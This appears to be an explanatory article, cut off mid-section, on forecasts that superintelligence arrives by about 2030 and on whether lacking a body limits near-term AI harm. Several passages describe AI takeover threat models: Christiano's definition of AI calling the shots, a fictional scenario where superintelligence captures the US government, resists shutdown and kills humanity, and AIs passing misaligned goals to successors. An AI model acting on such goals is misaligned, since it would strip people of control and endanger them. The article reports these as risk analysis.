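# Superintelligence by 2030: the forecasts, and whether AI's lack of a physical presence limits near-term harm

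## What the forecast says and the terms it uses

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, such as research, programming, planning and persuasion. Some researchers forecast that it will exist by about 2030, but most large surveys and expert panels have produced later dates. Some people accept that it may come soon but argue that it could do only limited harm at first, because an AI without robots, factories or laboratories has few ways to act on the physical world.

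A person can consistently believe both that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 and that AI's lack of a physical presence limits near-term harm. The first claim is about when an ability will exist, and the second is about how long its worst effects would take to follow. People on all sides use "superintelligence" for several abilities and "2030" as the date of several events, so some of their disagreement disappears once they agree on definitions.

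### Superintelligence and AGI

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make" (reproduced at organism.earth).

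In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outclasses the best human brains in almost every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His definition covers a single computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue. It excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects. Although they can do things that no individual can, they do much worse than one person at some tasks, such as real-time conversation. Bostrom's later definition, quoted by Wikipedia, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every domain that matters. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition to prohibit the technology until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it,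 refers to AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

"All humans" can mean each person separately or everyone working together. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, the MIT professor Max Tegmark used the collective sense, giving the example of a cluster of AIs smarter than all 8 billion people combined. Bostrom's 1998 definition and the forecasts for 2030 set a lower bar, the abilities of the best individuals. None of these definitions requires a body, so a system could meet any of them while confined to a data center. This makes it possible to argue that AI's lack of a physical presence would limit near-term harm.

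Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, a lower bar than superintelligence. Definitions vary so much that the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, largely abandons the term. Where the group, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, still labels a graph "AGI", it means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a far higher bar than matching an ordinary office worker. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, uses "superintelligence" more loosely, applying it to AI that can fully automate AI research and to AI that can do all digital tasks. The AI Futures Project has separate names for those two systems and reserves "superintelligence" for something stronger.

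### The ladder of milestones

The group uses a series of milestones instead of the term "AGI". The test for each is whose work the system could replace if it existed today.

An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI that codes well enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the AI Futures Project's model, an AC working alone must match the output of all the company's human coders working without AI, while using no more than 5% of the company's computing power. The company might still do better with human coders and AI together, and people may still decide what the code is for.

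A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) takes over those decisions too. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at roughly the point where a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. A SAR differs from an AC in its "research taste", the skill of setting research directions, picking experiments and learning from their results.

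Both of these milestones concern work inside an AI company. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) extends the comparison to the rest of the economy. Such a system is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. Under the group's test, a system qualifies if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It doesn't have to do all of those jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them with half of the country's AI computing power.

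Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to pass the same test at a much higher standard. The AI Futures Project measures ability in standard deviations, the usual statistical unit of spread, and requires that

(ASI − best human) = 2 × (best human − median professional).

If the best human in some field is 4 standard deviations above the median, or about one person in 30,000, then superintelligence is 8 above the best human and 12 above the median. No human population contains anyone near that level, so the top of the scale can't be checked against real people. The group calls its conversion from AI research skill to general ability very rough.

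The tests for TED-AI and ASI cover only remote jobs, which leaves out nearly all the manual work of nurses, electricians and machinists. Large surveys of AI researchers have used a different milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is reached when unaided machines do every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than human workers. A forecaster could therefore expect TED-AI in 2030 and HLMI in the 2040s without contradiction. Small changes in wording also affect forecasts a great deal. In a 2023 survey that the AI Futures Project cites, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was nearly 70 years earlier than the median date for full automation of all occupations.

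The early milestones matter to the forecast because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. In current usage, an intelligence explosion is a period of very fast AI progress driven by that process. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) builds on Good's idea, starting from AI systems that can design and build better AI systems.

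AI can keep improving itself without a fast takeoff. The AI Futures Project notes that a fast takeoff usually requires each doubling of capability to take less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 70% as long as the last, the second takes 8.4 months, the third takes about 5.9, and any number of doublings fits within 40 months, provided progress doesn't hit a limit. If each doubling instead takes 20% longer than the last, AI keeps improving but at a slowing pace. Self-improvement has no clear starting point, but Mowshowitz suggests treating it as under way once humans are less and less involved and there is reason to expect the acceleration to continue.

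### How to read a date

A careful forecast spreads probability over many years. The figures below are an invented example of such a forecast, made at the end of 2026, for when superintelligence will arrive.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 22% | 22% |
| 2028 | 14% | 36% |
| 2029 | 10% | 46% |
| 2030 | 8% | 54% |
| 2031–2035 | 21% | 75% |
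| After 2035, or never | 25% | – |

The mode, or modal date, is the single most likely year. Here it is 2027, though the forecaster gives that year only a 22% chance. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that superintelligence will have arrived. Here it falls in 2030, when the running total of the probabilities passes one half. The median is later than the mode because the distribution is lopsided, since superintelligence cannot arrive before the day of the forecast but could arrive many decades after it.

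Newspapers have confused modal and median forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which superintelligence appears by the end of 2027, took its title from the group's modal year; their medians were somewhat later. When the group published a new model in December 2025, the Guardian, the Independent and others compared the old mode with a new median or model output and reported a retreat. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives like-for-like figures. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, which is a real change but a smaller one than a comparison with 2027 suggests.

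A median alone also doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance only by 2085, according to the AI Futures Project. He has since moved to earlier dates, but forecasts typically have this shape, with a much longer gap between the median and the 90% point (here more than fifty years) than between the 10% point and the median (here five). A panel's median leaves out even more, because it is the middle answer among people who each have their own distribution. Some panels include superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments on world events.

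Many forecasts also carry a condition. Lifland and colleagues state theirs "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", so a pause by governments or companies would not prove them wrong. Their figures are therefore higher than the overall chance of superintelligence, which includes the possibility of a slowdown. Suppose the forecaster in the table gave the 54% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030 on the same assumption, thinks a deliberate slowdown 40% likely, and would give only a 10% chance if one happened. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 54% + 0.4 × 10%, or about 36%, and the median moves well past 2030. The AI Futures Project did not make its condition explicit until 2026. It acknowledged that it had been unclear before, with some of its forecasters already assuming no slowdown while its documents implied the opposite, so its older and newer dates are not exactly comparable.

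### Physical means and AI takeover

Physical means are anything that lets AI change the material world, including robots, connected machinery, laboratories, and people acting for it. An AI with no body can still have physical means, because a paid contractor, a deceived employee or a willing ally can act for it. The dispute is therefore about how much an AI could do with the physical means it can reach, and how soon it could get more. The extreme case is an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows very fast once robots and AI build more robots and factories.

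Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, defined an AI takeover in terms of control in his Hinton Lectures of November 2026. In a takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and anyone who tried to stop them, even the US president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during such a transition or soon after it, but his definition does not require deaths. He thinks a takeover that everyone survived would still end human self-determination.

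### Four dates for one forecast

In November 2026 Lifland wrote that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for human extinction, while others mean something milder, like gradual disempowerment. Mowshowitz, who records the exchange, lists six events that people have in mind when they discuss AI timelines, four of which matter most here.

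One kind of date is the capability date, when a system with certain abilities first exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it. All the milestones on the ladder are capability dates.

Superintelligence's effects in the physical world may come much later than superintelligence itself. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between when AI becomes able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it is actually doing half of all knowledge-work jobs. It gives a 50% chance that this gap will be less than ten years. That estimate covers lawful adoption, which involves regulators and staff training. An AI acting without permission would skip some of those steps but meet other obstacles.

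The point of no return is the moment after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, even if no one has yet been hurt. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that this is the date to plan around, and that it could fall years before AI holds open political control. In one of his examples, a very capable AI is still contained, but nobody knows how to make it safe and rivals are about to build and release their own. In another, weak and narrow AIs have become so profitable that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In a third, persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that governments can no longer take the risk seriously. Only the contained system is superhuman, so the point of no return could come before superintelligence. Kokotajlo added that people might lose influence gradually over several years, in which case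 no single day would mark the point of no return.

The date of mass death is also separate, and it may never come even if a takeover does. In the more pessimistic of the two endings of *AI 2027*, superintelligence exists by the end of 2027, is widely deployed, and captures the US government so thoroughly that a shutdown is very unlikely. According to the AI Futures Project's summary of the plot, a rapid build-up of robots follows, and the AI kills all humans only once it has enough robots. The Des Moines magazine Cityview (2025) quotes the passage describing the attack, which is set in mid-2030. In this story, the shortage of robots delays the killing by about two and a half years, but humans lose the power to prevent it well before then.

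## The case that superintelligence arrives by about 2030

People who expect superintelligence by about 2030 mostly argue that AI will speed up AI research. AI companies already use AI for much of their programming. If AI also learns to choose and interpret experiments, a company could do far more research than its human staff can manage, and each better system would help build the next. Eli Lifland, interviewed on the AI risk research podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*), thinks AI could fully automate coding soon, and that AI better than people at everything could plausibly follow within months or a year.

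### Simple extrapolations

Some forecasters reached dates near 2030 long before AI could write useful code. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted AGI in the late 2020s by comparing the growth of computing power with estimates of how much the human brain uses. The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a surprisingly good record, although the roboticist Hans Moravec used it in 1988 to predict AGI by 2010. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra added estimates of algorithmic progress to the method and got a median of 2050. Tom Davidson's later model, which also allowed for AI speeding up research, gave 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and with updated figures his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

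Another method extrapolates revenue. In late 2025 the leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project gives this some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work, but every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually slowed. Both methods concern AGI, and superintelligence would need a further step.

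### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project tries to include that step in its own model, which it published in December 2025 and has revised several times. The model simulates many possible futures, each with different values for the uncertain inputs, and the spread of results gives a probability for each date. Data support only some of the inputs, and the group chose the rest by judgment.

The simulations track "effective compute", the computing power used to train the leading AI multiplied by a factor for better algorithms and data. If a company uses four times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows twelvefold. Lifland prefers extrapolating by effective compute to extrapolating by calendar date because investment, chip supply and research staff can't keep growing at their recent rates into the 2030s. That slows progress,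 while AI assistance speeds it up by getting more research out of the same staff.

The model's first stage covers the automation of coding. The original version relied on the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of coding task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the AI completes at a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%. AXRP's host gave the latest 50% horizon as 14 hours, and Lifland thought it had been about two hours a year earlier. The model extends this trend until it reaches the horizon that an Automated Coder would need. Nobody knows what that horizon is. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that a one-month horizon at 80% success might be enough, or that the required horizon might be 100 years.

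Lifland expects the trend to steepen. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have no finite time horizon, so a trend that eventually reaches that point has to bend upward. He also thinks an AI that can carry out a 100-year project already has nearly all the skills needed for a 500-year one, while going from one-minute to five-minute tasks takes many new skills. These are reasons to expect faster growth at some point, but they don't show when. Lifland chose how sharply the trend steepens partly from his intuitions about how hard each jump is, and gave some weight to how well the curve fits past results.

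Once AI writes all the code, a company can set up experiments quickly but still has limited computing power to run them, so progress depends on research taste. The model places AI's taste on the scale of human researchers and raises it as effective compute grows. AI first replaces the researchers with the worst taste, which helps only a little. Later it outperforms all of them, and the company's research improves as quickly as the AI's taste does. The time from an Automated Coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher depends on how good AI's taste is at the start, how quickly it improves and how much the shortage of computing power slows experiments.

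In the last stage AI does all the research, and the feedback loop sets the pace. The model uses a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a company whose software has become four times as efficient needs twice the research effort to keep the same growth rate. Better taste increases effective research effort without more experiments. If taste improves quickly enough, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without more chips. The group calls this a "taste-only singularity".

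It happened in 38% of the December 2025 simulations that used Lifland's inputs. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before, but progress continued because companies kept adding computing power. The model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, so Lifland adjusted its results toward a faster takeoff. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and a 60% chance within three years. So one of the group's leading forecasters thought it quite possible that AI could automate all coding in 2027 and still not reach superintelligence by 2030.

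### Which inputs move the date

The assumption about time horizons had the largest effect in the original model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing one input, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon gets, could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. When Kokotajlo replaced his steepening curve with steady exponential growth, his forecast for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also assumed that the horizon would keep doubling about every four months, as it had recently, the forecast became 2030.

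This led the group to look for other methods. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put most weight on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the method assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

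In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift's excess over 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives an arrival date of May 2028. The table changes one estimate at a time, using alternatives that the update mentions, and applies the formula above to get each date.

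| Estimate changed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None (Kokotajlo's medians) | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.2, the top of the range METR measured | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 1.04, the bottom of that range | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32, the full model's median figure | September 2028 |

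These dates depend most on how much AI helps today, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees may overestimate their own speedup. METR thought its measured figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might require them to work without it. Even so, every date in the table falls before mid-2030. The method is much less sensitive to its inputs than the time-horizon method, but it assumes that uplift will keep growing exponentially for several more doublings.

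Thomas Kwa's model, in a February 2026 METR note, tests whether an early date depends on the group's more aggressive assumptions. It has 8 inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It leaves out time horizons and any separate measure of research taste, and in it AI never automates every research task. Humans do the rest, so if AI does a share *f* of the tasks, research labor speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). Automating half the tasks doubles the speed, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100, though computing power still limits what the extra labor achieves.

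Kwa's median date for 99% automation of AI research and development was late 2032. The date moved most when he changed how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much more efficient AI has to become to automate further tasks. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. He had spent about 15 hours on the work and didn't put much weight on the exact year. His results support the general argument better than the 2030 date, because cautious assumptions delay the outcome by a few years without preventing it.

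### The group's dates, 2025 to August 2026

The group published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In its scenario, AI makes software research 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and comes close to automating all coding in early 2027. Superintelligence follows within about a year. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group began writing, but it had moved to 2028 by publication. His co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would probably move more slowly.

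With Lifland's median inputs, the December 2025 model moved the arrival of a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of the speedup AI provides before it can do all coding. The older model had ignored diminishing returns to software research, and a programming error had made the early speedup too large. Expecting slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, accounting for the computing power needed for experiments added another, and smaller changes added the rest. The AI Futures Project says these corrections changed its members' views more than new evidence about AI did.

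Besides confusing mode with median, press coverage of the new model mixed up the forecasters. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report that relays the Guardian's story, attributes a new superintelligence date of 2034 to Kokotajlo and his co-authors. At the time, the group's website defaulted to results based on Lifland's median inputs, and the AI Futures Project later complained that reporters had presented them as Kokotajlo's view. The site now defaults to Kokotajlo's inputs.

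The group's dates have moved earlier since then. These are its medians for the Automated Coder:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the April change mainly to faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo had estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months and now thought four months was more likely. He also reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, this second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

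In August the group estimated dates separately from coding uplift, revenue and time horizons. Kokotajlo got nearly the same answer from all three, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three himself, and the group acknowledged that its members might have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the pace in the group's own story, *AI 2027*. At 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

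The ranges remained wide, with Lifland giving a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070. Halstead's model results gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, but he thought this was overconfident and lowered his forecast to 60%.

Earlier in 2026 the group had published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments do not act. That is later than in *AI 2027* but close to what the group's members were forecasting at the time.

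### The update of November 10, 2026

The group's dates moved much more sharply in November. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speedup, which put its effect on research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, the August version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

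All the group's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. For Lifland this was a move of about three years, from a median of around 2030. They also give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
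| Extend the recent growth of AI research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth of staff's self-reported speedup | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in speedup for each added point on a general capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

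The estimates are close together but not independent, because nearly all depend on METR's report or on figures from Anthropic. An error in either would shift several estimates at once. The February date also comes from a small, unusual share of simulations, in which AI had already sped up research far more than the group expected. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. They said they had posted the update quickly and might have made modeling errors, though they did not think such errors would change their main conclusions. They also said they could not yet confidently explain why their model had been wrong.

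People who expect superintelligence by about 2030 reply to the charge of overreacting that most of these extrapolations assume AI's growing role in research won't speed progress up any further. If it does, the dates should be earlier.

If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in 2027, about three years would remain to reach superintelligence before the end of 2030. An Automated Coder should arrive no later than that researcher, so Lifland's older estimate would give about a 60% chance of reaching superintelligence in time. The chance should be higher if he is right that early coding automation and fast takeoffs tend to go together. He thinks that if automating coding takes relatively little computing power and algorithmic progress, reaching superintelligence probably takes relatively little more.

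### Other forecasters

Paul Christiano once argued that AI would take off slowly. In November 2026 he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within one year if development does not slow, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). He defined superintelligence as AI that is much better than humans at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. He had changed his mind because of two developments in the previous two months, AI's strong performance on research problems in mathematics and computer science and the evidence from METR and Anthropic that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He said his most obvious past mistake had been to expect slower progress.

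The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts that by 2030 there will be AIs "at least as good as the best human experts in every field", according to The Long Game, a podcast about national security. Such AIs would meet most of the definition of Top-Expert-Dominating AI, but not the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence. Patel's date is about three years later than the group's November forecast for roughly the same level of AI.

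Mowshowitz expects fast progress, though in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 under 50%, "but not so far under". Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. He argues that when progress is exponential, a small error in the estimated rate of acceleration can produce a large error in the predicted date. He therefore advises against any plan that would fail either if superintelligence arrived in 2027 or if it arrived later.

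Cotra, who now works at METR, said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her alongside Kokotajlo and Christiano, and notes that they belong to a small community and that Cotra and Christiano are married to each other. People who talk regularly and read the same reports can change their views together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. The article also found that most of this community still expects the most extreme risks to be a few years away, not a few months.

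### What company leaders have predicted

The heads of the leading AI companies have given similar dates for several different milestones. *AI 2027* noted in April 2025 that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years.

Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away and could take longer. Two to three thousand days from then would be between early 2030 and late 2032. The AI Futures Project quotes him as writing in January 2025 that OpenAI was aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". That October he announced an internal goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and said that OpenAI might miss it. This milestone is closer to the Superhuman AI Researcher than to superintelligence.

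Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI". In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he defined it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work on its own for days or weeks. It would have no body but could control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. He thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports a narrower prediction he made at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, that the industry was 6 to 12 months from AI that could do most software engineering from start to finish. Such a system would be close to an Automated Coder, but the prediction does not cover research taste.

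Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind forecasts AGI, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have. In January 2025 he thought it was probably three to five years away. A year later, at Davos, he gave it about a 50% chance by the end of the decade. Such a system could still fall well short of superintelligence, so his forecast is more cautious than the dates suggest. Other Google leaders have said the feedback loop is already under way. The Random Archivist, in *2027*, quotes the company's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October 2026 that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill".

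Elon Musk has made the boldest predictions. In March 2024 he posted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. The second milestone is superintelligence in the collective sense. In January 2026 he expected AI to surpass any single human by the end of 2026 or in 2027, and humanity as a whole by 2030 or 2031. Both dates had moved back by one or two years in the less than two years between his predictions.

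All four men benefit when investors, customers and recruits believe that very powerful AI is close. Altman's company depends on outside investors to pay for computing power, Hassabis runs a division of Alphabet, and Musk's SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. These leaders can also see unreleased systems and internal research that outsiders can't. Kokotajlo and colleagues treat the views of AI company researchers as weak evidence for a similar reason. If no insiders thought an Automated Coder was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do expect one is some evidence for it.

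### Calls for a slowdown

Christiano's one-in-three estimate and the AI Futures Project's dates both assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Several of these forecasters want it to be slowed.

Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to give a Superhuman AI Researcher the goals they intend, and that an AI with the wrong goals could pass them on to the successors it builds. They also think China could probably steal the method for training such an AI, and perhaps the AI itself.

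Christiano wants companies to pause improvements to frontier algorithms until their security and their ability to control AI have caught up. He warns that if a developer paused in the middle of an intelligence explosion, someone could steal its powerful system. The developer would then face a close rival and find it hard to keep waiting. On this view, companies need to improve their security before they build the system, or pausing may be too risky.

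Some proposals would limit the speed of AI development without stopping it, which supporters call "pacing". Amodei called for this in an essay of September 12, 2026. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, he set out five elements he wants in AI legislation and described steps Anthropic had taken on its own, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. OpenAI has proposed tracking progress by how well its models predict text before later stages of training, which could help with pacing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 23, 2026.

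Of these proposals, a ban or a long pause could delay superintelligence well past 2030. A limit on computing power might delay it by much less, because algorithms could keep improving. The AI Futures Project changed its model in August partly to estimate such effects. The model now simulates the leading company's training run directly, so the group can test the effect of a policy that reduces the computing power available for that run.

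## The case for later dates: surveys, expert panels and sceptics

Many of the forecasters who expect superintelligence by about 2030 know one another and rely on the same few reports. Larger and more varied groups have given later dates, and the gap is often decades. But most of the surveys of these groups were about something other than superintelligence, and small changes to a question changed the answers substantially. Individual sceptics also argue that current AI lacks kinds of learning that more computing power won't supply.

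### The AI Impacts surveys

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. It wrote to people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before, and offered them $50 each. According to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 people replied, or 15% of those with working addresses. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were about two-thirds as likely to take part as the average person contacted.

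The survey's best-known question was when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that outperform human workers at every task, would be feasible. Each respondent gave three years, each paired with a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's answers and averaged the 1,714 curves. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the average curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

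A year earlier, the same method had given 2060. The date had moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved by thirteen in the year after ChatGPT's launch. Because it shifted so much after one eventful year, it is a weak guide to the 2040s.

Another 774 people answered a question about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their average forecast gave a 10% chance of this by 2037 and a 50% chance only by 2116, 69 years after the 50% date for machines that could do every task. The gap is strange, because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job.

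Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but it exceeded sixty years in all three surveys, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. The two groups saw different material. People in the occupations group first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think of harder cases. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

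The forecasts also depended on how the question was phrased. Half the respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a given probability of arriving, and their answers put the 50% point in 2040. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive by a given year, which moved the 50% point to 2057.

Both milestones include physical work, so neither is equivalent to superintelligence in software. The physical work makes HLMI harder to reach, but the required level of performance is lower, since machines only have to beat human workers, not far surpass the best of them.

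The survey came closest to asking about superintelligence in three questions about an intelligence explosion, each put to about 300 people. One described the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Of all respondents to the question, 29% called it likely or quite likely and 47% called it unlikely or quite unlikely.

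The other two questions were about what would happen after HLMI. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years, and 80% within thirty. For machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", the medians were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. Even this milestone was less demanding than superintelligence, because "vastly better" could mean vastly cheaper.

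Multiplied together, the 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and the 10% chance of a jump within two years give about a 1% chance of such machines by 2029. The true figure for these respondents was probably higher, because people who expect HLMI early may also expect faster progress afterwards, and superintelligence in software wouldn't have to wait for machines that can do manual work. Still, very few AI researchers in 2023 seem to have thought superintelligence by 2030 likely. They answered three years before the evidence from METR and Anthropic that changed the minds of Christiano and the AI Futures Project.

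### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Superforecasters were even more doubtful in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Over four months, 169 superforecasters and experts made and debated forecasts (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). One question was when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
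|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27–32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12–15 people) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Experts on AI (5 people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The institute also entered some of the superforecasters' estimates into Ajeya Cotra's model, which gave about a 3% chance that enough computing power for a transformative AI would be available by 2030. This estimate is only partly independent of Cotra's, because the institute kept her assumptions about how much computing power such an AI requires.

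Only five people in the table specialized in AI, so their 9% is weak evidence of the field's views. The superforecasters were a larger group of skilled generalists, but they finished forecasting in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They put the chance of very powerful AI by 2030 at 1%, an estimate too old to carry much weight against forecasts from November 2026.

### The LEAP scenarios for 2030

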